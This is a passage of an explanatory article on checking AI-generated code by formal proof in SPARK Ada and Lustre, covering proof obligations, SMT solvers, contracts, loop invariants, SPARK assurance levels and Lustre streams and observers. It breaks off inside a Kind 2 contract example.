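# Checking AI-generated code by proof: SPARK Ada, Lustre and other restricted languages

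## What does it take to check generated code by proof?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does. A tool translates the program and a precise statement of what it must do into logical formulas, then tries to prove them. If the proof succeeds, the statement holds on every run, including runs nobody tested. Engineers have used this method for decades on software in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants whose failure could kill people. Much of that software is written in restricted languages, which are languages or subsets of languages that omit features to make analysis and proof easier. SPARK is a subset of Ada, a general-purpose language. Lustre is a small language for control systems, in which a program is a set of equations over sequences of values.

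Language models have given the method a new use. A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text, including program code. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs tools and acts on their output over many steps. Agents write code faster than people can review it, and Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, adds that such code can pass a review and still be wrong. Larger systems are more likely to contain errors. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's calculation that if each module has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a system of a thousand modules has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of five thousand has less than a 1% chance. The figures are only illustrative because the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. But they show how modules that are nearly always correct can still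 make a large system too unreliable for uses such as aircraft.

### Tests and proofs

A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Consider a function that returns the midpoint of two positions in an array, a step that binary search repeats. In SPARK its declaration could read:

```ada
function Midpoint (L, H : Natural) return Natural
  with Pre  => L <= H,
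       Post => Midpoint'Result in L .. H;
```

The last two lines are a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, in a form a tool can check. A specification attached to a component is called a contract. It states what the component assumes about its inputs (here, that L is no greater than H) and what it guarantees about its outputs (here, that the result lies between them). The obvious body for the function returns (L + H) / 2. This passes every test on arrays of ordinary size but fails when L + H exceeds the largest integer the machine can hold, usually 2,147,483,647, which happens only with positions beyond the billionth. The contract allows about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 73 years.

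A prover treats L and H as unknowns instead. For each operation that could fail, and for each guarantee in the contract, it generates a proof obligation (also called a verification condition), a logical formula that must be proved for that check to hold. The obligation for the addition is:

> if 0 ≤ L ≤ H ≤ 2,147,483,647, then L + H ≤ 2,147,483,647

The prover passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether many kinds of logical and arithmetic formulas can be satisfied. The solver looks for values that make the "if" part true and the "then" part false, and it can find L = 1 and H = 2,147,483,647. Such values are a counterexample, a concrete case (or, for some programs, a sequence of inputs) in which a property fails. If the programmer changes the body to L + (H − L) / 2, no such values exist. The solver proves this for all 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs by reasoning about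 the formula, without running the function.

Tests often miss faults in generated code. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave 500 real bug reports from Python projects to the model Claude Opus 4.8. Its patches passed all the hidden tests for 85.0% of the reports. Other language models then wrote extra tests, each of which counted only if the human programmers' fix passed it and the model's patch failed. These tests lowered the pass rate to 58.2%. They treat the human fix as the standard, so some of the drop may come from cases where nobody had settled the right behaviour, but that alone probably doesn't explain a drop of nearly 27 points.

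The same experiment bears on why a specification has to be formal. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification in structured English, 97.8% of the patches passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0% survived the audit. With a formal specification, which the model could verify its work against, the average pass rate was 95.1% on tests alone and 94.2% when a pass also required a proof. The comparison is rough because an audit and a proof are different kinds of check.

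A reported proof can be relied on only if the tool is sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true, given its stated assumptions. AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, takes its definition of soundness from DO-333, the avionics supplement on formal methods, under which a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". A sound tool may still fail to prove something true, which leaves a correct program with an unproved obligation until somebody finds a way to help the solver.

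### Undecidability and the case for a smaller language

No tool can decide, for every program and every property, whether the program has that property. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever divides by zero. If we add a final line that divides by zero to any program P that contains no division, the new program divides by zero exactly when P finishes. The tool could then tell whether P finishes, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules out a general procedure for that. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs share or that none has. A real computer has finite memory, so a tool could in principle answer the question by listing every state the machine can be in, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states.

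Tool builders can handle this problem in two ways. They can let the tool stop without an answer on some programs, which is safe as long as everyone treats those programs as not proved. Or they can narrow the language so that programmers can write few or none of the programs that defeat the tool. SPARK and Lustre each combine the two approaches, in very different proportions.

SPARK excludes comparatively little of Ada. AdaCore aims to include as much of the language as can practically be verified automatically at present. Most of the exclusions in AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* concern ways for one part of a program to make hidden changes to another, such as through two names for the same data. SPARK keeps loops, recursion and dynamic memory, so verification remains undecidable. The restrictions simplify the proof obligations, and the programmer addresses much of the remaining difficulty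 by adding hints such as loop invariants, which are statements that are true at every pass of a loop.

Lustre is far more restrictive because it is designed only for controllers, programs that repeatedly read inputs, compute and set outputs. The 1987 paper *LUSTRE*, by Caspi, Pilaud and colleagues, requires that outputs depend only on present and past inputs, that a program run in a fixed amount of memory, and that the time for each step be predictable. The time requirement excludes unbounded loops and recursive functions. These rules make Lustre unsuitable for software such as a word processor, but they also make some programs easier to check. If all of a program's variables are true-or-false values, it has a finite number of states, and a model checker, a tool that explores the states a system can reach, can in principle go through them all. *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language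 LUSTRE*, by Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues (1991), describes checking a monitoring program for a nuclear plant this way, using graphs of at most about 1,000 states. The program computed with real numbers, but the graphs stayed small because they left out most of the numerical detail.

Even so, a checker can still return "don't know". Integers with no upper limit give a Lustre program infinitely many states, which makes checking it undecidable again. Kind 2, a model checker for Lustre, accepts such programs and uses SMT solvers on them. One of its methods is k-induction, which assumes a property for k consecutive steps and tries to show that it holds at the next. If the attempt fails, the tool raises k and tries again, possibly forever, so users set a limit on k in advance, as *ReLIC* (2021) explains for a related tool. The designers of Lustre had the same problem with their compiler, which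 must establish that certain true-or-false sequences are always equal, an undecidable question. The compiler of Caspi and colleagues therefore accepted two sequences as equal only if they had the same name, which meant that it rejected some harmless programs.

### Four claims

People who call a piece of generated code "checked" may mean any of four things:

1. The code obeys the language rules.
2. The code cannot crash.
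3. The code meets its specification.
4. The code does what its users wanted.

The claims grow stronger down the list, and the evidence for one of them does not carry over to the next.

Checking code by proof takes more than obeying the language rules. The faulty version of Midpoint, whose addition can overflow, is legal SPARK. AdaCore's manual distinguishes legality rules, which the tools enforce at compile time, from verification rules, which need deeper analysis. A SPARK program with unproved obligations can still compile and run as ordinary Ada, so a report that a model's SPARK code compiles doesn't show that any of it would pass the prover.

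"Cannot crash" means that the code has been proved free of run-time errors, so no execution overflows, divides by zero, indexes outside an array or reads an unset variable. The tool derives what must be proved from the language's own rules, with one obligation for each check Ada would otherwise make while the program runs. This makes the proof comparatively easy, because nobody has to specify what the program should do. The result is also easy to overrate, since a function that always returns zero never crashes, even when zero is the wrong answer.

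A proof of functional correctness shows that the code computes what its specification states. The repaired Midpoint meets its contract, but so does a body that just returns L, because L always lies between L and H. A binary search built on that body would still find its target, but it would step through the array one element at a time. The contract is too weak, and a better one would also require that the distances from the result to L and to H differ by at most one.

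No prover can check the last claim, because what users want is not a formula. Ma and colleagues concede that, for their own benchmark, nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language. In Philipp's project, a coding agent wrote a SPARK implementation of SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, and swapped two fields in the formula that derives the encryption keys. GNATprove, the tool that analyses SPARK code and tries to prove its obligations, proved all of them, but none covered the order of the fields because no contract specified it. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet came out wrong.

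Language models have trouble writing formal specifications. When Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write them from bug reports, only 56% passed an audit by other language models. The specifications that failed usually described some functions correctly but left out others that the repair also had to change. The 56% figure is an estimate, because the auditing models can make mistakes too.

SPARK users have their own scale, which AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* sets out in five levels. Stone means the code is valid SPARK, so it follows the language rules. Bronze covers correct initialisation and data flow, and together with silver it covers the absence of run-time errors. Gold and platinum are proofs against a specification. Gold covers key properties, and platinum covers the full requirements. No level checks whether the requirements themselves are right.

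### Writing, checking, repairing

In the basic cycle, a model receives a request, writes code and often contracts, and runs the checker. The checker returns the obligations it could not prove, their locations in the source and sometimes a counterexample. The model then edits the code, contracts or hints and runs the checker again, until everything is proved or the budget runs out. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) summarises this division of labour as "agents propose, solvers verify". Meyer describes much the same routine for people, who specify a little, implement a little, attempt a proof and correct whichever part was at fault. Finding that part takes judgement, because an unproved obligation can result from a bug, a missing assumption in a contract, or a true formula too hard for the solver.

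The cycle does not require anyone to trust the model. Necula worked out the principle in *Proof-Carrying Code*, long before language models wrote programs. A computer receives a program from an unknown source, together with a proof that the program respects a safety policy. The computer can check the proof quickly without knowing anything about the sender. The policy must be set beforehand, because a sender free to choose it could choose one that permits anything.

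In SPARK, by contrast, GNATprove and its solvers look for the proof themselves, and whoever writes the code supplies only hints. The hints don't have to be trusted either, because GNATprove must prove a loop invariant before relying on it, so a false one makes the proof fail. One instruction, `pragma Assume`, does make the prover accept a statement without proof, so a careful project has to control its use. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through and saw no difference in the quality of the result. This is one supervisor's impression, not a controlled comparison, but it is what one would expect if the checker sets the standard the code must meet.

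Checking code by proof still requires trusting everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the running system: the prover, the compiler, the hardware, the assumptions about the surroundings, and the specification. Together these are called the trusted base. The specification is a particular problem when a coding agent writes the code, because the agent often writes the specification too. If it misreads the request, it can put the same mistake into the contract and the code, and the two will then agree. In Philipp's project, the agent wrote the specifications and a person reviewed them against the published standards. For Midpoint, the reviewer would have only two lines to read, but would still have to notice that returning L satisfies them.

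## How does SPARK make a program provable?

To prove anything about a program, GNATprove has to determine from the source text what each statement changes. That can be very hard in full Ada, because one part of a program can make hidden changes to another, so SPARK bans or limits the features that allow this.

The name stands for SPADE Ada Kernel and dates from 1988, according to IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019). The designers started with a subset of Pascal and considered Modula-2 and C before settling on Ada. In the 1990s the developers of the Eurofighter Typhoon adopted SPARK for the aircraft's most critical software, at first only for its language rules and data-flow checks, because the provers and computers of the time were too weak for more. Provers have since improved a great deal. British air traffic controllers have used iFACTS, a set of tools containing more than 200,000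 lines of SPARK, since 2011, and its developers used proof to rule out run-time errors. The chip maker NVIDIA is a more recent user, and its *Unit Implementation* sets programmers a target of zero warnings, errors and check messages for every subprogram, which is Ada's word for a function or procedure.

### What SPARK leaves out of Ada

SPARK restricts aliasing, where two names refer to overlapping memory. Suppose a procedure sets its parameter A to 0 and its parameter B to 1. A should be 0 when the procedure finishes, but it may not be if the caller passed the same variable for both. A prover that allowed for aliasing would have to consider every pair of names that might overlap, which for ten variables means 45 pairs. SPARK rejects such calls instead. According to AdaCore's summary of the rules, a parameter that a procedure may write must not overlap with another such parameter or with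 a global variable that the procedure uses. Parameters may share memory that the procedure only reads. Assigning to one variable therefore cannot change another, unless the programmer deliberately places both at the same address.

Pointers create aliases by design, and SPARK had no pointers until 2019. It now allows them under an ownership policy like Rust's. At any point in the program, a piece of memory has either one name that the program can use to read and write it, or several names that the program can use only to read it. After the assignment `Y := X` between two pointers, Y owns the memory, and GNATprove rejects any use of the data through X until X receives a new value. A program can also lend memory for the length of a block, after which the original owner may use it again. The policy lets GNATprove treat the data as part of the pointer variable, so the formulas look much like those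 for code without pointers. It also excludes some common structures, such as doubly linked lists, in which each element has two pointers to it.

SPARK forbids side effects in ordinary functions. Ada lets the compiler choose the order of the two calls in `F (X) + G (X)`, so if F changes a variable that G reads, the sum depends on that choice. The ban also makes the functions usable in contracts, where `F (X)` has to mean the same thing each time it appears. A newer rule allows functions with side effects if the programmer marks them as such, but a call to one may appear only in a few places, such as alone on the right-hand side of an assignment.

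Ordinary functions must also terminate, because GNATprove turns a function's contract into an axiom, a statement that the solvers assume without proof. If a contract required an impossible result, such as a number larger than itself, a function that never returned would still satisfy it, and the solvers could prove anything from the contradictory axiom. GNATprove checks for such cases, but AdaCore warns that contracts no function could meet may still make the analysis unsound.

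A contract can also specify which global variables a subprogram uses. `Global => (Input => G1, In_Out => G2)` means that the subprogram reads G1, reads and writes G2, and touches no other global variable. If the programmer omits the `Global` contract, GNATprove generates one. According to AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts*, the generated contract is precise when the body is in SPARK but may be coarse when the body uses full Ada.

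Parameters follow a similar rule. The caller must fully initialise an `in` parameter before the call, and the subprogram must fully initialise an `out` parameter before it returns. GNATprove therefore reports a procedure that sets only one of the two fields of an `out` record, even if no caller ever reads the other field. This is stricter than Ada and sometimes a nuisance, but it lets the prover assume that a variable holds a valid value of its type whenever the program reads it. Programmers can relax the rule for individual variables, but doing so requires more contracts and more proof.

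The subset keeps growing, and AdaCore's *SPARK Reference Manual* now covers contracts for the exceptions a procedure may raise and for calls that end the program. SPARK still bans backward `goto` statements, which can create hidden loops, and controlled types, for which the compiler inserts calls that don't appear in the source. GNATprove analyses each concrete use of generic code (templates with parameters such as types) rather than the generic code itself, so a check can pass for one use and fail for another.

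### From source code to solver

Here is the faulty midpoint function from the previous section in full, with Lo and Hi as the two positions:

```ada
function Midpoint (Lo, Hi : Natural) return Natural
  with Pre  => Lo <= Hi,
       Post => Midpoint'Result in Lo .. Hi
is
begin
   return (Lo + Hi) / 2;
end Midpoint;
```

GNATprove first checks legality, and the function breaks no rules. Flow analysis then follows each path through the code and records which variables the path reads and writes. It would report a variable that some path reads before setting, but it finds nothing wrong here. Because it ignores the variables' values, it can also raise false alarms, for instance when a loop reads the part of an array it has already filled.

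GNATprove then translates the function into WhyML, the input language of a separate verification tool called Why3, which generates the proof obligations. Some checks come from the programmer's assertions and postconditions. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh explain that the rest come from the Ada manual, which defines checks for overflow, ranges, array indexes and division by zero, and from the SPARK manual, which adds checks such as those on loop invariants.

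For Midpoint, the obligations that matter concern the addition and the postcondition. Both start from the assumption 0 ≤ Lo ≤ Hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1, which combines the type Natural with the precondition:

> Addition: Lo + Hi ≤ 2³¹ − 1
>
> Postcondition: Lo ≤ (Lo + Hi) / 2 ≤ Hi

Each formula goes to the SMT solvers with its conclusion negated, so any solution is a counterexample. If at least one solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), there is no counterexample, and GNATprove counts the obligation as proved. Philipp ran four solvers in 2026: Alt-Ergo, Colibri, cvc5 and Z3.

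The obligation for the addition fails, as before. For example, if Lo = Hi = 2³⁰, the sum is 2³¹, one above the largest value. But the postcondition holds for whole numbers. Lo ≤ Hi gives 2 × Lo ≤ Lo + Hi ≤ 2 × Hi, and halving each part gives the required range, even after the division rounds down. GNATprove can prove the postcondition because, after reporting the possible overflow, it assumes the addition did not overflow.

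Published proofs of binary search once covered only the second formula. Meyer recounts in Communications of the ACM that several versions "proved correct" computed the midpoint in this way. Their proofs treated the variables as mathematical integers, which never overflow. Joshua Bloch's Google blog post *Extra, Extra* (2006) reported the same fault in Java's standard library, where it had been for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

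The repaired body returns Lo + (Hi − Lo) / 2. The difference Hi − Lo lies between 0 and Hi, so the subtraction cannot overflow. Half the difference is no more than the whole, so the final sum lies between Lo and Lo + (Hi − Lo), which equals Hi. These bounds prove both the overflow check and the postcondition.

The files that GNATprove sends to the solvers are much longer than these formulas because they also define the types and functions involved. SMT-LIB (2020), a public collection of solver problems, includes one overflow check from a binary search in SPARK. The file for that check is nearly 17,000 bytes long and contains 49 assertions.

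### One subprogram at a time

GNATprove proves each subprogram separately. When it analyses a subprogram's body, it assumes the precondition and has to prove the postcondition. When it analyses a caller, it has to prove the precondition at the call, as AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts* describes, and may then assume the postcondition. In general, it doesn't analyse the called subprogram's body when it checks the caller.

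In an example from the University of Edinburgh, a procedure `Increment` adds 1 to X and requires X to be below `Integer'Last`, the largest integer. A second procedure, `Add2`, requires X to be at most `Integer'Last − 2` and calls `Increment` twice. GNATprove can prove the precondition of the first call. But if `Increment` has no postcondition, GNATprove treats X as possibly any integer after that call, so it cannot prove the precondition of the second, although the program is correct. With the postcondition `X = X'Old + 1`, where `X'Old` is the value of X before the call, GNATprove can prove that X is at most `Integer'Last − 1` after the first call, which satisfies the precondition of the second.

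GNATprove proves each subprogram separately, so the programmer usually has to write a contract stating what callers rely on, even when it is plain from the body. As AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* explains, GNATprove can treat a simple local subprogram without a contract as if its body stood at the point of call. Otherwise, separate proofs are worth the extra writing. A programmer or coding agent can rewrite a body without affecting any caller's proof, as long as the new body meets the same contract. They can also prove a caller before anyone has written the body of the subprogram it calls. Separate proofs also keep the formulas smaller, and *Managing the Proof Context in SPARK* (Dross, Huguet and Kanig, 2026) describes control over how much information the solvers receive as the key to proving larger programs.

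### What a loop invariant must say

Contracts describe what happens between subprograms, but a loop can defeat the prover inside a single one. GNATprove can write out the passes of a simple `for` loop one after another if there are fewer than 20. Otherwise it needs a summary of what the loop has achieved so far. The following procedure, simplified from AdaCore's *Loop Examples*, finds the largest value in an array of up to 1,000 natural numbers:

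```ada
procedure Find_Max (A : Arr_T; Max : out Natural)
  with Pre  => A'Length > 0,
       Post => (for all J in A'Range => A (J) <= Max) and then
               (for some J in A'Range => A (J) = Max)
is
begin
   Max := 0;
   for J in A'Range loop
      if A (J) > Max then
         Max := A (J);
      end if;
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all K in A'First .. J => A (K) <= Max);
      pragma Loop_Invariant
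        (for some K in A'First .. J => A (K) = Max);
   end loop;
end Find_Max;
```

A procedure that always returned 2,147,483,647 would satisfy the first part of the postcondition, so the second part requires the result to occur in the array.

At the loop, GNATprove discards what it had established about the variables that the loop modifies, here only Max, and relies on the invariants instead. The rest works like mathematical induction. In the first pass, J is the first index. Max starts at 0 and no element is negative, so after the `if` statement Max equals the first element and both invariants hold. Now assume that they hold after some pass. In the next pass, if the new element is larger than Max, it becomes the new Max, which is then larger than every earlier element and occurs in the array. Otherwise Max stays the same and the new element is no larger. Either way, the invariants hold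 again. In the last pass, J equals A'Last, so the two invariants become the postcondition.

The same proof attempt would expose a common mistake. If the array could hold negative numbers, the procedure would return 0 for an array containing only −5. GNATprove could not prove the second invariant for the first pass, because 0 doesn't occur in the array.

An invariant can be true but useless, like `Max >= 0`, which holds at every pass but gives no information about the elements. It can also claim too much. If the procedure's first invariant covered the whole array instead of only the part up to J, it would state what the procedure is meant to achieve, but it would be false in most early passes and the proof would fail. AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants* gives four requirements: GNATprove must be able to prove the invariant in the first pass and in later ones, and the invariant must be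 strong enough to prove the checks inside the loop and those after it.

Loops that modify an array usually need a further statement that the elements the loop has not yet reached are unchanged. AdaCore notes that programmers often forget this statement because it seems so obvious. GNATprove adds it automatically in simple cases. To prove that a `while` loop ends, the programmer can also supply a loop variant, a quantity that only increases or only decreases with each pass and cannot do so forever.

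### Ranges and ghost code

Types can do some of the work of contracts. Suppose Lo and Hi have this type instead of Natural:

```ada
subtype Position is Natural range 1 .. 1000;
```

The sum of `Lo` and `Hi` is now at most 2,000, so the original `(Lo + Hi) / 2` passes the overflow check. GNATprove must prove that every value assigned to a variable with a declared range lies in that range, and it can then assume the value is in range wherever the program reads the variable. In AdaCore's experience, precise types and simple contracts avoid most false alarms about run-time errors.

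Some specifications need information that the program never stores, such as what an array contained before a loop changed it. Programmers can keep this in ghost code, which exists only for specification and proof. GNATprove checks that ghost code has no effect on ordinary variables, so the compiler can leave it out of the finished program. A ghost procedure can also serve as a lemma, with the premises as its precondition and the conclusion as its postcondition. GNATprove proves it like any other subprogram, and calling it where the conclusion is needed lets the solvers use that conclusion. For complicated data structures, ghost code can be several times as long as the program.

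### How much to prove

The five assurance levels describe how much of this work a project takes on. The table follows AdaCore's account. Each level includes the guarantees of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What the project establishes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code obeys SPARK's rules | Rewriting code that relies on pointers or side effects |
| Bronze | Correct initialisation, no harmful aliasing, no unintended use of global data | Flow analysis, up to an hour for a large program |
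| Silver | No run-time errors, except running out of memory | Proof, up to a few hours for a large program; simple contracts and some loop invariants |
| Gold | Key properties, such as a rule about which states may follow one another | Contracts for those properties, from people with some experience of the tool |
| Platinum | All the functional requirements | Complete contracts and, very likely, some manual proof |

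The faulty Midpoint reaches bronze, since flow analysis ignores the values that make it overflow, and the repaired one reaches silver. AdaCore recommends silver as the default target for critical software and calls platinum rare because of its cost. GNATprove typically proves 95% to 98% of run-time checks automatically, which would leave 200 to 500 for somebody to deal with in a program with 10,000 checks. A program free of run-time errors can also run faster, because it can do without the checks that Ada makes as it runs, which usually add about 10% to the running time.

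GNATprove runs the same way for the silver and gold levels. It tries to prove whatever contracts the program contains, so it can finish with no unproved checks whether the program has thorough postconditions or hardly any.

### When a check stays unproved

A check can go unproved because of a bug, a missing annotation or a limit of the tools. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* distinguishes bugs in the code from bugs in the assertion. It also divides tool limits into cases where GNATprove's model of the language is too imprecise, the solver runs out of time, or the solver lacks the reasoning ability to find the proof.

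AdaCore's binary search example shows how hard it can be to tell why a proof failed. The program computes the midpoint, Med, with the repaired formula, yet without loop invariants GNATprove reports that Med might be outside the array. The code is correct, but the limits of the search, Left and Right, change in the loop, and GNATprove needs an invariant stating that they stay within the array. With that invariant added, the postcondition still fails, because the program must also establish that the target can't be outside the part still being searched. AdaCore first adds invariants stating that the element just before Left is smaller than the target and the one just after Right is larger. In a sorted array this is logically sufficient, but the solvers don't complete the proof in the time available. They succeed once the invariants state that every element before Left is smaller than the target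 and every element after Right is larger.

GNATprove gives some help in diagnosing a failed proof. For the binary search, it suggests, as a possible fix, that the loop "should mention Med in a loop invariant". Where it can, it adds a counterexample, as in "divide by zero might fail (e.g. when B = 0)", a message shown in notes from the University of Edinburgh. A full counterexample is a trace of variable values at several points in the subprogram, according to *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (2021). The tool also narrows a failed property down to its smallest unproved part.

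A counterexample does not by itself prove that the program is wrong, because the formula it satisfies may allow values that the program never produces. Without the loop invariants, a counterexample for the binary search could give Left a value that it never takes. SPARK contracts can run as ordinary checks, so a programmer can test the program with assertions switched on. If an assertion fails, either it or the code is wrong. If none fails, the programmer can then add intermediate assertions to find where the proof fails, and give the solvers more time. Programmers can also justify a check by hand, and AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output* describes a summary table that counts these checks separately from those the tools proved.

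GNATprove can't prove some properties because its translation of the program leaves out information the proof needs. For example, `Image` turns a value into text, but AdaCore's *GNATprove Limitations* notes that the prover has no information about the result except a limit on its length. Giving the solver more time would therefore not prove that the text shows the right number.

The solvers' own limits are mostly in arithmetic. They handle sums, comparisons and division by a constant well, which is all that Midpoint needs. Products of two variables are much harder. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from sums and products, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Machine integers have a finite range, but there are still far too many combinations to try. A lemma often helps, such as the fact that if a ≤ b and c ≥ 0, then a × c ≤ b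 × c, and AdaCore supplies a library of them. Bit-level code can be hard to prove too. Of the 49,280 obligations in Philipp's project, the solvers could not prove one about byte positions in an encryption scheme and another about rearranging an 8 × 8 block of bits. The coding agent proved both in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive prover in which the user supplies the steps and the tool checks them.

Floating-point arithmetic does not follow all the ordinary laws of algebra, because the machine rounds after each operation. Adding 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0 in the usual 64-bit format. Solvers therefore cannot rearrange such sums as freely as they would with whole numbers, and long calculations quickly become too hard for them. AdaCore's *Semantics of Floating Point Operations* states that SPARK treats infinity and "not a number" as invalid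 values, so GNATprove must also prove that neither can occur. GNATprove's results assume that the hardware rounds to the nearest representable value.

Trigonometry is harder still, because no finite combination of sums and products gives an exact sine. In *Auto-active Verification of Floating-point Programs via Nonlinear Real Provers*, Rasheed and Konečný (2022) had to extend the normal proof process to verify SPARK code for such functions against tight error bounds. They transformed the proof obligations and passed them to specialised provers, including dReal and MetiTarski, that can reason about functions of real numbers. A team with only the standard solvers can still prove that a routine computing an angle never divides by zero or overflows, but it will probably need tests to show that the angle is accurate.

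## How does Lustre make a program provable?

GNATprove needs contracts at calls and invariants at loops because so much can happen inside them. A Lustre program has only one loop that matters, the endless cycle of reading inputs and computing outputs, and each pass is one step. A tool proves a property of the program by showing that it holds at every step.

Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs invented Lustre in Grenoble in the 1980s. They based it on the block diagrams that control engineers had long used, in which boxes stand for operations and lines for signals. In the mid-1990s Airbus and the electrical equipment maker Merlin Gerin backed an industrial version called SCADE, short for Safety Critical Development Environment. *Scade 6* (Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, 2017) describes the original SCADE as little more than Lustre with a graphical editor. Its main attraction was a code generator,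 first released in 1999, that met the certification standards for critical software. In 2008 a new version of the language, Scade 6, added state machines and better support for arrays. By 2017 engineers had used SCADE in about a hundred avionics systems at level A, the level for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

### Streams, nodes and delays

Every variable in Lustre stands for a stream, an infinite sequence with one value per step. The unit of a program is a node, a set of equations that turns input streams into output streams. The following node, from a course by Garoche and Pesin (2026), adds up its input `i` and starts afresh whenever `r` is true:

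```lustre
node sum (i: int; r: bool) returns (s: int);
var ps: int;
let
  ps = 0 -> if r then 0 else pre s;
  s = i + ps;
tel
```

The expression `pre s` means the value of `s` at the previous step. It has no value at the first step, so the arrow supplies one: `x -> y` takes its first value from `x` and all later values from `y`. The operator `fby` ("followed by") combines the two, so `0 fby s` means the same as `0 -> pre s`. Here is a short run of the node:

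| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| `r` | false | false | false | true | false |
| `ps` | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| `s` | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The equations hold at every step, like equations in algebra, and are not commands to carry out in order. The programmer could swap the two lines without changing the program, because the compiler works out which value to compute first.

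Lustre assumes that each step finishes before the next inputs arrive. A proof can therefore treat a step's outputs as simultaneous with its inputs and ignore how long the computation takes. According to *The Lustre V6 Reference Manual* (Jahier, Raymond and Halbwachs, 2025), engineers check this assumption once the program is on its target machine, by comparing the computing time with the interval between inputs. The digital watch that Colaço and colleagues use as an example runs every 10 milliseconds, so each step must finish within that time. If a step takes longer, proofs about the Lustre program no longer apply.

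### What is left once the loops are gone

Lustre has no reassignment. Each variable has one equation and therefore one value per step, so the aliasing that SPARK needs special rules to prevent cannot occur. Lustre also has no dynamic memory, and a program can refer back only a fixed number of steps, so it cannot, for example, store every sensor reading since the controller started. Unbounded loops are excluded, and a node may not call itself, directly or through other nodes. Version 6 allows recursion over constants known at compile time, such as the length of an array, because the compiler can write out all the calls in advance.

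What remains is a finite list of state variables (the ones whose previous values the program uses) and a rule for updating them. Larraz, Viswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond model checking of idealized Lustre in Kind 2*, write such a system as

> S = ⟨s, I(s), T(s, s′)⟩

where s stands for the state variables, I is a condition that the initial state must satisfy, and T is the transition relation, which holds when the program can move from s to s′ in one step. For the node `sum`, the initial condition is s = i. The transition relation is s′ = i′ + (if r′ then 0 else s), with primes marking values at the next step.

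Lustre equations translate almost word for word into formulas. In *Scaling up the formal verification of Lustre programs with SMT-based techniques*, Hagen and Tinelli (2008) treat each stream as a function of the step number n. The equation `x = y -> y + pre z` then means that x(n) is y(0) if n = 0, and y(n) + z(n − 1) otherwise. An SMT solver can work with such formulas directly, even if unbounded integers give the program infinitely many states.

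### Checks before any proof

The formulas are only useful if the equations give each variable exactly one value at each step. A Lustre compiler checks this without any specification from the programmer. The Scade 6 compiler runs four analyses for this and stops at the first one that fails.

The first analysis checks types, much as in other languages. According to Colaço and colleagues, programs that pass it access arrays only within their bounds. GNATprove has to prove this property.

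The second checks clocks. A clock determines at which steps a stream has a value, and `x when h` keeps only the values of `x` from steps at which `h` is true. This lets part of a program run more slowly than the rest. The compiler rejects `x + (x when h)` because the two streams have different clocks. If `h` were true at every second step, the program would have to add the hundredth value of `x` to a value that arrives about a hundred steps later, and it would have to store more and more values for as long as it ran. Scade 6 keeps this check simple by treating two clocks as equal only if they have the same name.

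Next comes causality, which excludes circular definitions such as this pair:

```lustre
x = y + 1;
y = x + 1;
```

No numbers satisfy both equations. The compiler also rejects the pair `x = y; y = x`, which any number would satisfy. Lorch, Larraz and Tinelli note in *A Lustre Primer for Kind 2 Users* (2024) that the rule excludes every circular dependence within a step, whether or not the equations have a solution. A delay removes the circular dependence. If the second equation in the first pair becomes `y = 0 fby (x + 1)`, then `y` depends only on the previous value of `x`, and its values are 0, 2, 4 and so on.

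The last analysis checks initialisation. The expression `a and not pre a` detects when `a` turns true, but at the first step `pre a` is undefined. Scade 6 accepts the expression inside a program as long as no output of the main node can depend on the undefined value. The usual repair is to write `false -> a and not pre a`. Kind 2, a model checker for Lustre, only gives a warning and treats the undefined value as arbitrary, so it reports a property as proved only if the property holds for every possible value.

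A program that passes these checks has exactly one output and next state for each state and input, but that output can still be wrong. In their manual, Jahier and colleagues show a node that computes a sine and a cosine from each other, which the compiler rejects as circular. The compiler accepts the node once they insert delays, but they note that it "does not work very well".

### Properties written in Lustre

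Lustre programmers can write specifications in Lustre itself. A synchronous observer is a node that watches the inputs and outputs of another node and returns a single true-or-false stream, which should always be true. This one for `sum` simplifies an example by Garoche and Pesin. It checks that if the input has never been negative, the total isn't negative either:

```lustre
node total_ok (i, s: int) returns (ok: bool);
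var clean: bool;
let
  clean = (i >= 0) and (true -> pre clean);
  ok = clean => (s >= 0);
tel
```

The variable `clean` stays true until the first negative input and is false from then on. The symbol `=>` means "implies". Engineers can run an observer alongside the program during testing, or give both to a model checker, which tries to prove that `ok` is always true.

Observers can express safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. They can't express a guarantee without a deadline, such as "if the heating is on, the temperature eventually exceeds 10 degrees", because no finite run can violate it. As Bourke points out in *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems* (2023), adding "within 5 minutes" turns this into a safety property. This limit matters little for controllers, because a guarantee without a deadline is rarely much use.

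Kind 2 also accepts contracts. This one, placed between the heading of `sum` and its equations, is equivalent to the observer:

```lustre
(*@contract
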